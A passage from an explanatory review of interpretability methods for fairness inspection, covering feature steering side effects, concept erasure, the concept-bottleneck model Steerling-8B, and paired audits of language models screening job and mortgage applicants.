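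| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Shift, 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| Shift, 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but an average selectivity of 0.3 means the combined side effects were about three times as large. A few features scored above 1, so clean steering is possible for some concepts. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently lower the scores, and in one case selectivity nearly doubled. The side effects therefore can't all come from autoencoders that mixed science with positive sentiment.

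They also don't seem to come from probes that pick up more than one concept, since each probe identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others.

The generated text gives some idea of what steering does. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about buying a box of pencils. With the science feature turned up, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the autoencoder was trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the story was about a girl with a heart condition who was also "brave".

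The researchers then steered two features at once. If the features interact, the joint effect should differ from the sum of their separate effects. But the sums predicted the joint effects well, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint, meaning that they act on separate parts of the activation space.

The test itself produces some of this additivity. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of a steered direction reaches the last layer unchanged, and a linear probe on that layer adds up the contributions. Shift autoencoders work on the last layer itself, where additivity is almost automatic.

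### How both results can be true

Suppose a feature w is 1 when a text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, and a feature p is 1 when the text is positive and 0 otherwise. Later layers combine them into a score for tone:

T = 4p + w

A probe classifies a text as positive if T is above 2.5. T is 0 or 1 for texts that are not positive and 4 or 5 for positive texts, so the probe is always right, whether or not the text mentions a woman. Each feature also responds to exactly one concept, so a reading test would find nothing wrong.

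An inspector sets the gender feature w to 5 in a text that is not positive. T rises to 5, and the probe classifies the text as positive. Changing w has changed the tone, although w never responded to tone. Yet the two features don't interact, since raising w from 0 to 5 adds 5 to T, raising p from 0 to 5 adds 20, and raising both adds 25.

The reading test measures what makes a feature active, while the side effect comes from what later layers do with it. Earlier work cited by Mueller and colleagues found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that best control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues compared two ways of choosing features, by their correlation with the label and by their estimated effect on the probe. Features chosen by effect changed the concepts much more but were slightly less selective.

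Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, propose training features to have almost orthogonal (nearly perpendicular) directions, and derive a bound on how far interference between features can spread. Such training should reduce side effects from overlapping directions. In the example, however, T would still depend on both w and p even if they were exactly perpendicular.

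The example also shows a limit of the steering test. Setting w to zero lowers T by at most 1, which never changes the probe's answer. A fairness inspector usually sets a feature to zero, and this can have small side effects even when raising the feature to five times its normal maximum has large ones.

### Switching off gender

A feature that responds only to gender can therefore still be inadequate for a fairness inspection. Switching it off may leave other gender features active, and may also disrupt later layers that use it for legitimate purposes. The inspector can detect this disruption only by measuring unintended effects as well as the intended one.

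In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for this kind of damage in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. A model needs information about gender to complete "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she", but it relies on a stereotype if it also completes "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she". For each kind of sentence, they searched for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that reproduces at least 80 percent of a model's behaviour. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped words fully reproduced the model's ability to infer it from pronouns.

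The overlap extended to single neurons. Switching off the neurons most important for stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to get factual gender right. This damage did not show up on some bias benchmarks, because a model that no longer connects "woman" with "she" can look less biased.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, had more success with sparse autoencoder features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They asked the model to assign genders and races to 400 names, where the answer is legitimate information, and to 41 professions, where it is a stereotype. They measured bias by how far the answers for professions were from an even split between groups. Then they switched off up to 100 features per layer, using several methods to choose them.

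When features were chosen for their effect on the model's answers about names, gender bias fell by 6.1 percent and accuracy on names rose by 0.8 percent. Race bias fell by 34.2 percent, and accuracy fell by 2.1 percent. But switching off features that ranked high for both their effect and their correlation with race could raise race bias by more than 95 percent. Features chosen only for their correlation with race in the profession task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5 percent and barely reduced bias.

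The successful choice reduced race bias for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Many of the features involved responded to formal or technical language rather than to words about race or gender, so an inspector who searched for features with demographic labels would have missed them.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and the recognition of groups use separate mechanisms, which seems to contradict Veloso and Schütze. The two studies used different models and tests. Veloso and Schütze also switched off neurons rather than features, and neurons worked worse than features in the biography experiment. But the large differences between Shan and Mueller's selection methods suggest that the separation is fragile, at least for race.

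Acting on an unchecked interpretation can also make a classifier much less accurate. In *UNMASK* (2026), eight suspected shortcuts in a BERT classifier of film reviews passed a first screening, but a causal check showed that none was a real shortcut. When the researchers tried to correct the classifier for them anyway, most methods made little difference, but LEACE, which erased the whole sentiment subspace, reduced accuracy from 92.07 to 72.22 percent. The test used a single training run.

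### Subspaces instead of single features

If a concept takes about ten features, the natural unit to inspect may be a subspace, meaning all combinations of several directions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues this for models that represent images and text together. Replacing 100 of the 512 coordinates in the vectors of face photographs hardly reduced how well a linear probe predicted race, gender or age.

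A subspace can be tested as strictly as a single feature. Naowarat and colleagues measure purity and interference as well as retention and leakage. Purity is high when a probe cannot predict a second concept from the subspace. Interference is the probe's error on that second concept after the subspace is removed. The table gives their retention and leakage results for gender in BERT's vectors of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5 percent.

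| Vectors and method for finding the subspace | Gender read inside | Gender read outside |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, linear classifier | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Original BERT, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions, linear classifier | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions, LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 |

Even LEACE left gender clearly detectable in the fine-tuned model, which is the closest to what an employer would use. Naowarat and colleagues computed the subspace from one set of biographies and tested it on others, so LEACE's guarantee, which covers only the data used to compute the subspace, did not apply.

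Interference depended on which concept was erased. Removing gender from the original vectors with LEACE raised the error on professions only from 25.3 to 26.5 percent, but removing the 28 professions raised the error on gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. The profession subspace has many more dimensions, so it has more room to overlap with gender. If an audit finds that removing one concept does little damage to another, removing the second may still damage the first.

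All four measures come from probes, so they don't show how a finished model's decisions would change after an erasure.

### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption that a direction has the same meaning everywhere in the activation space. They divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre μ and ten local directions, the columns of a matrix W. An activation x in a region is approximately

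x ≈ μ + Wz

where z holds its ten local coordinates. The centre might stand for film genres, and the local directions for differences between fantasy, television series and detective stories. Training needs no labels. The researchers used 100 million activations for each set of regions in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Concepts were still spread across multiple regions. Of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent with all three. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Because these related regions are next to each other, an inspector who finds one knows where to look for more. A sparse autoencoder's list of features has no such built-in order.

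The researchers tested interventions on data from *Ravel* (2024). This benchmark measures whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and change it in the model's answers. The supervised method in the last column learns from examples which directions to change.

| Model and attribute | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
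| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Regions beat the autoencoders on every attribute and came close to the supervised method on Llama. However, the researchers used labelled examples to pick the relevant regions and directions, so only the discovery of the regions was unsupervised.

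In a separate steering test on Gemma, moving an activation towards a region's centre had roughly twice the median score of the autoencoders. The score measures whether the text is fluent and about the right concept, but not whether other concepts changed too, so it can't show whether regions avoid the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured.

### What artificial sentences and small models leave open

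Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text and that they tested only four concepts, each with a few fixed values. None of the four is a protected attribute. Gender could be easier to change separately than sentiment because pronouns mark it clearly, or harder because it is connected with names, jobs and family roles throughout a model's training text.

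The steering test also changed one feature at a time, although the reading test had shown that a concept usually takes about ten. Changing all ten together might control the concept with a smaller change to each feature and fewer side effects, or the side effects might add up. If side effects add in larger groups as they nearly do in pairs, an inspector could predict the total by measuring each feature's side effects separately and adding them.

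It is also unclear how the results change with model size. Gemma has about thirty times as many parameters as Pythia, and its features were no more selective on average. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested interventions on the larger Llama 3.1 8B that turn one concept into another, and counted how often they made a previously correct answer about a third concept wrong. The most effective method scored 0.56 for changing the target and made 21 percent of the other answers wrong. The method with the fewest side effects made 6 percent wrong but scored 0.16 on the target. Side effects persist in a model of this size, at least with these methods, and an inspector who reports only how well an intervention changed its target omits them.

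## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to route its output through named concepts

The features in the last two sections came from models that were not trained to keep concepts apart. Researchers had to find the features and work out what they stood for, and steering one usually changed other properties of the text. With a concept bottleneck, developers choose and name the concepts first, then train the model to make its predictions through them.

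### From classifiers to text generators

A concept bottleneck is a layer with one unit for each named concept. A simple final layer, usually linear, computes the prediction from these units. In a hiring classifier, for instance, if the unit for repair experience had a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 2, it would add 1.6 to an applicant's score. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers whose training data had a label for every concept.

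Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, automated the labelling of text with concepts because labelling a large collection by hand is expensive. To classify Yelp reviews, they used ChatGPT to generate 248 concepts typical of positive and negative reviews, including "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". A second model scored how similar each review was to each concept. The researchers then set a score to zero if it was negative or if the concept belonged to a different class from the review. They trained a pretrained language model to reproduce the resulting scores in its concept layer, and fitted linear weights from the concepts to the classes.

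The correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1 to 98.1 percent, slightly above the 97.8 percent of an ordinary fine-tuned model. But it also ties each concept to the review's correct sentiment label. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that calls a restaurant overpriced gets a target of zero for that concept. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". Researchers use the term concept leakage when a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Some of the accuracy gain may come from this leakage.

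Sun and colleagues present switching off a concept as a way to make predictions fairer. When they switched off the unit named "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews complained about the price. The predictions for the other 21 percent also depended on the unit, although its name didn't fit those reviews. A complaint about prices is not a protected attribute, and the experiment did not compare groups of people.

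Generating text is harder, because the next word depends on far more than a list of concepts can cover. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their generator, based on Llama3-8B, ordinary unnamed units alongside the named ones. The output layer could rely on the unnamed units alone, so they trained these units against an adversary that tries to predict the concepts from them. The concepts were the class labels of each dataset, such as four kinds of news or fourteen kinds of encyclopedia entry.

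The table shows how often the named units identified the right concept in a text, and how often turning up a unit produced text about its concept.

| Dataset | Detection, no adversary | Detection, with adversary | Steering, no adversary | Steering, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.3% | 98.6% | 69% | 95% |
| News (AGnews) | 94.2% | 94.4% | 52% | 85% |
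| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.3% | 99.2% | 21% | 76% |

Without the adversary, the named DBpedia units detected their concepts almost perfectly but had little control over the text. Adding the adversary largely fixed this, but successful steering doesn't prove that the unnamed units had lost the concept. A newly trained or nonlinear probe might still detect it there, as probes did after adversarial training on tweets.

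### Labelling the training text

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that routes its output through tens of thousands of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1.35 trillion tokens (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Its concepts shape the model from the start of training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to find features in a finished model.

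No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one.

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, with a target length of 150 tokens for ordinary text and 256 for mathematics and code. A 24-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral described each chunk with about 10 to 15 short tags.
2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest. After the researchers had merged near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained.
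3. They trained a small annotator on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

They also made three short lists by hand or by prompting rather than clustering: about 80 tones, 8 labels relevant to AI alignment and 38 kinds of demographic reference. These brought the total to 33,732.

The labels are noisy. The Mistral model that had written the tags and named the concepts also rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present. The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts and 2.94 for the annotator's predictions, which Steerling learned from. Because the model was rating its own work, its scores may not reflect its own mistakes. However, people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher.

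### A word's score as a sum

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, its 32 Transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to the output layer, which has a weight vector for each word in the vocabulary. The dot product of h and a word's weight vector is that word's score, and the model is more likely to write words with higher scores.

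Steerling's concept module sits between the last Transformer layer and the output layer, and splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, contains the known concepts. Each has a learned direction, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is built the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels in the training data. The residual ε is what remains of h. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active at any position.

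Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the model has to complete a sentence about a woman who works in a hospital. The output weights are (2, 1) for "nurse" and (2, 0) for "doctor".

| Part of h | Vector | Adds to "nurse" | Adds to "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: hospital care | 0.7 × (2, 0) = (1.4, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Known: reference to women | 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| One discovered concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
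| Residual | (1.1, 0.5) | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 6.0 |

"Nurse" leads by 2 points, which makes it about 7.4 times (e²) as likely as "doctor". Half of the lead comes from the reference to women. If an inspector sets that activation to zero and leaves the residual unchanged, the lead falls to exactly 1 point, and "nurse" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "doctor". The inspector can calculate this change from the table, but with a sparse autoencoder or a probe they would have to run the model.

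The residual must stay fixed because, if the module recomputed it, it would include the missing vector (0, 1), and the scores would return to 8 and 6.

The sum is always exact because the residual is everything that the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to h even if the activations were random numbers, so an exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

The split is also not unique. In the example, the discovered concept's vector (0.5, 0.5) equals 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2), so the module could have left that concept out and set hospital care to 0.95 and the reference to women to 0.75. The scores would stay the same, but the reference to women would account for three-quarters of the lead instead of half. Steerling has 134,928 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many of them must overlap. Giving each concept its own direction doesn't prevent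 this overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that it is how the module avoids superposition.

The sum covers only the last step of the computation. It shows how much each concept adds to a word's score, but not why the 32 layers below activated that concept. Suppose a hiring model activates "repair experience" more strongly after the word "he". The higher score would appear in the sum under "repair experience", and the concept for men might not appear at all.

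Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. They offer a separate method that estimates how much each input word affects an output word, by comparing the actual word with the mask token that hides words in training. Because Steerling was trained on many masked words, the mask is a more natural replacement for a missing word than the blank vectors that such methods usually use. An inspector could use this method to check whether "he" affected the score, then look for the concept through which it did.

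### Training the parts to stay separate

The usefulness of the sum depends on the training, which minimizes four losses together. The first is the ordinary error in predicting hidden words.

The second, the concept loss, compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark which word expresses the concept, so the module combines the activations of the chunk's masked tokens into a probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

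The third, the reconstruction loss, makes the residual small by training the discovered concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

The fourth, the independence loss, penalizes covariance between the known and discovered parts. It is meant to stop discovered concepts from duplicating known ones. In a second training phase after pretraining, the researchers added a similar penalty for covariance between the known part and the residual.

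These losses only partly disentangle the concepts. The independence loss compares the known concepts as a group with the discovered ones as a group, so it does not separate nursing from women if both are known concepts. Like the simplest forms of concept erasure, it also detects only linear relationships. Information about gender could therefore remain in the discovered concepts in a form that has no covariance with the known ones.

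Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because it carries information that the model needs. When they removed it from a smaller test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fell from about 36 to 31 percent.

### How well the names fit

A language model named the concepts, and it can give almost any group of words a plausible name, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most typical of the chunks labeled with it. They ranked the words by lift, which is a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency in all chunks. A word that makes up 2 percent of the words in a concept's chunks and 0.1 percent of the words overall has a lift of 20.

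Nine annotators first tried to name the concepts from the word lists alone. They found a recognizable concept in 55 percent of cases, a borderline one in 27 percent and mostly noise in 17 percent. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
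| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The language model evidently names concepts as well as people do. But the word lists came from the labelled text, and the study did not use Steerling's activations. It therefore shows that the names fit the labels, but not whether they fit what the trained model computes.

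A measure called known concept alignment estimates how well a concept's learned direction matches its name and description. It finds the words whose scores the direction raises most and has a language model rate how well they fit the concept. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" matching. This average covers a sample of concepts and can hide poor matches, which is a problem for an inspector who needs one particular concept to be right.

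Steering is a more direct test, and the first version of Steerling did poorly on it. The researchers amplified 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
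| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them, even though each had its own named place in the model. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model had not been trained with such interventions. They added short training phases that rewarded the model for activating the pushed concept and for writing words typical of it. The combined score rose almost to the level the earlier version had reached with a simple prompt.

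The benchmark doesn't record whether steering one concept also changed others, so Steerling's steering could have the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured for sparse autoencoder features. One known side effect is that subtracting a concept's direction not only lowers the scores of words that point the same way but also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. For instance, suppressing a concept about academic publishing made the model favour "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers prevented this in the output layer by applying the subtraction only to words whose scores it lowers.

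### Interpretability in larger models

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models to see how the measures change with size and data. Besides alignment, they used three measures:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which concepts a new chunk contains.
- Concept independence loss is the covariance penalty between the known and discovered parts.
- Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual, counting each of the three parts by its absolute size.

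In the example above, the concept contribution to "nurse" is (3.8 + 1.5) / 8, or 0.66. This measure counts both known and discovered concepts. Named concepts alone contribute 3.8 / 8, or 0.48, and the paper doesn't report this smaller share for Steerling.

All four measures improved with more computing power, both in diffusion models and in ordinary models that write one word at a time. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating the known part from the discovered part, perhaps because a longer vector has more room. More training data mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. These results go against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

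The table gives the values for Steerling itself at three stages. Lower is better for the first two measures and higher for the others.

| Measure | After pretraining | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

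Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects concepts well, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a test on new text, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

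The independence loss, the measure closest to disentanglement, rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell after changes to the training, and was highest in the instruction-tuned model, the version that people would chat with. Guide Labs report that Steerling had a lower loss than forecast from smaller models, but this is true only of the simpler forecast, which used total computing power alone and gave 2.16 for the model that scored 1.55. The forecast that treated model size and data separately gave 0.62, and it fitted the smaller diffusion models better.

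The forecasts also extrapolate a long way. Among the smaller models with a concept module, the largest used about 31 times as much training compute as the smallest, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest.

### The cost in performance

The concept module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest test model but only 4 percent in Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the model grows. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 percent in the largest models. They found that adding the module changed the relation between computing power and prediction error by a small amount that stayed the same as models grew.

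Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8 percent, about 6 points higher, which puts Steerling about 11 percent behind in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After instruction tuning, the gap was wider on a different set of six benchmarks, where Steerling scored 33.6 percent and five comparable models averaged 45.4. All these competitors appeared between 2023 and early 2025, so they are well behind the best models of 2026.

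The comparison can't show how much the concept module hurts performance at this size, because Steerling also differs from its competitors in training data, computing power and design, and the researchers didn't train an 8-billion-parameter version without the module. They attribute some early weaknesses to other choices, such as hiding too many words late in pretraining and including too little mathematics and code.

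### Information hidden behind a concept's name

The most serious objection to using such a model for fairness inspection is leakage, where a concept holds information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that might also encode gender. The sum would still correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, even though the name is incomplete. They distinguish causal faithfulness, where the numbers correctly describe a concept's effect, from semantic faithfulness, where the name correctly describes the concept. Their architecture guarantees causal faithfulness for the final step, but semantic faithfulness depends on training.

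Several concepts together can reveal information that none of them reveals alone. Suppose a hiring model gives men activations of 0.9 for "repair" and 0.8 for "tools", and gives equally qualified women 0.8 and 0.9. An inspector would see both concepts in every application and no concept for gender. But if the output layer gives "repair" a weight of 5 and "tools" a weight of −5, men score 0.5 and women score −0.5.

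Steerling's main defence is teacher forcing. During training, the module sometimes replaces its predicted activations with the correct labels before the output layer uses them. A label is either 0 or 1, so it can't carry hidden differences such as 0.9 versus 0.8, and the word-prediction loss can't train the module to produce them. Early in pretraining, the module always used the labels. The share of activations replaced by labels then fell to half, and it fell to zero during the second phase of training because no labels are available when the model is in use.

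This defence seems to help. In a test on smaller models, alignment reached about 3.7 when half of the activations still came from labels, but stalled near 2.6 when that share fell to zero during pretraining. Steerling kept its alignment when the researchers phased out the labels later. But from then on, nothing prevented training on word prediction from adding extra information to the activations. Alignment wouldn't detect this leakage because it measures which words a concept promotes, not what makes the concept active. The paper reports no probe for the extra information.

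Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offer a stricter standard from outside the company, although Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper. Their theory sets three conditions for a model that a person with limited time can understand:

1. A concept's activation must rise whenever the person would say that more of the concept is present.
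2. Any change to the input that leaves the concepts the same must leave the output the same.
3. The output must depend on the concepts in a way that the person can follow, such as a weighted sum.

Steerling's output layer meets the third condition, if a person can follow a sum of up to 160 concepts and a residual.

It doesn't meet the second for the concepts that an inspector sees. At most 32 named concepts are active at a position, and the discovered concepts or the residual can change the output while these stay the same. Barbiero and colleagues measure such violations as the share of the output's sensitivity that lies outside the directions that change the concepts, so a value of 0 means that the output depends only on the concepts. For example, if the only concept responds to the first of two numbers and the output changes by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second, the violation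 is 1 − 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.64.

Counting all 33,732 known activations instead would make the second condition too easy to meet. Together, they could encode all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state, including any information about gender, and any output would then depend only on "concepts".

The first condition rules out leakage. Suppose people rate a woman's repair experience at 0.80 and a man's at 0.75, but the model's activation adds 0.1 for men. The man then scores 0.85 and the woman 0.80, which reverses the human ranking. An auditor could check for such reversals by having people rank applications on a concept and comparing their rankings with the activations, both within and between groups. None of Steerling's four measures makes this comparison.

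Barbiero and colleagues also report that language models designed according to their theory perform as well as equivalent ordinary models, and conclude that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed. Steerling, in contrast, was less accurate when tested without its residual.

### Demographic concepts without a fairness test

Neither the Steerling paper nor the later post reports a fairness test. Madsen and colleagues did not compare the model's decisions or errors between groups of people, probe its parts for a protected attribute, or switch off a demographic concept to see which outputs change. They also give no separate results for the 38 demographic labels, so it is unknown how accurately the annotator assigned them or whether they are among the concepts that did not respond to steering at first.

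Like Mercatali and Freitas's gender variable, the labels record which groups a passage refers to, which can differ from the writer's own group. An employer who switched off every demographic concept would remove some explicit references to gender, but not necessarily the clues in the applicant's dialect, hobbies or work history.

The biased biographies of nurses and professors that Marks and colleagues used would make a good first test. Researchers could train a classifier on Steerling's concepts, switch off the demographic ones and see whether the classifier still relies on gender. They would also have to train new probes for gender on the remaining known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual, since the training allows all three to encode gender.

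## Looking for race and gender inside models that screen job and mortgage applicants

Two studies compared ordinary language models' decisions about different groups of people and then examined the models' activations. Unlike Steerling, these models were not trained to keep concepts apart. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps between groups in hiring decisions and nearly closed them by editing the activations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no gap in mortgage lending decisions but concluded from the activations that their main model was biased anyway. If they are right, a regulator who tests only decisions will miss some biased models.

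### The paired audit

Both studies begin with a paired audit, in which the auditor writes two applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or gender, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to test employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that résumés with typically white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). Unequal rates among real applicants are hard to interpret because the groups can differ in qualifications, but a paired audit keeps the qualifications identical.

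Only the pairs with split decisions provide evidence of a gap. Gao and colleagues showed 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models and asked whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. With b splits one way and c the other, it computes

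(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and four showed no significant gap.

The gap can be small even when there are many split decisions. Llama-3.1-8B split on 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. If those splits had been evenly balanced, the gap would have been zero, even though the name changed the outcome in each of those pairs. An auditor should also report the number of splits and compare it with the number for two names from the same group, since a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race.

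### Hiring gaps that appear with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white woman or man. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. With little else in the prompt, four open models had average race gaps of 2 points or less, which agrees with earlier findings that such instructions work.

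The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details to the prompts. They named Meta as the employer, gave the job's locations and pasted in text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B then recommended interviews for Black applicants 11.6 points more often than for white applicants, averaged over the four instructions. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed race gaps of roughly 6 to 9 points. All the substantial gaps that the details produced favoured Black and female applicants, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

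Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering shrank the gaps. But the gaps returned, at about 5 to 8 points for race, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case where a model cited race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns. In one pair, the model called a government and military career transferable when the applicant was a Black woman, but counted the same career against a white man.

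Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention. One language model suggests attributes that might matter and rewrites applications to add or remove them, and another checks whether the screening model's reasoning cites them. With résumés from the hiring study, they found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and applicants with Black-sounding names, which the reasoning did not mention. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers, a bias nobody had thought to test for. Models differed in how often they mentioned such attributes. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers and 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. An employer who reads a model's explanations may therefore notice the use of race in one model and miss it in another.

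### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

To close the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They found the race and gender directions using short, artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study, so the edit had to work on résumés it was not designed for. Each activation in the following example has only two numbers.

1. Average the activations for each group. Suppose the average is (1, 3) for white applicants and (7, 7) for Black applicants.
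2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (6, 4), and divide each number by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Scaled to a length of 1, it becomes the race direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u. The values are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 for white applicants and 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.8 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 6.4.
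4. Move every new activation along u until it reaches 6.4. An activation of (8, 7) lies at 10.4, so the edit subtracts 4u and leaves (5.6, 3.8).

The model repeats the last step for race and gender at every token in every layer. Setting the value along u to zero also worked for two of the models but badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models. The midpoint may do less harm because it lies between values that the model already produces for real groups.

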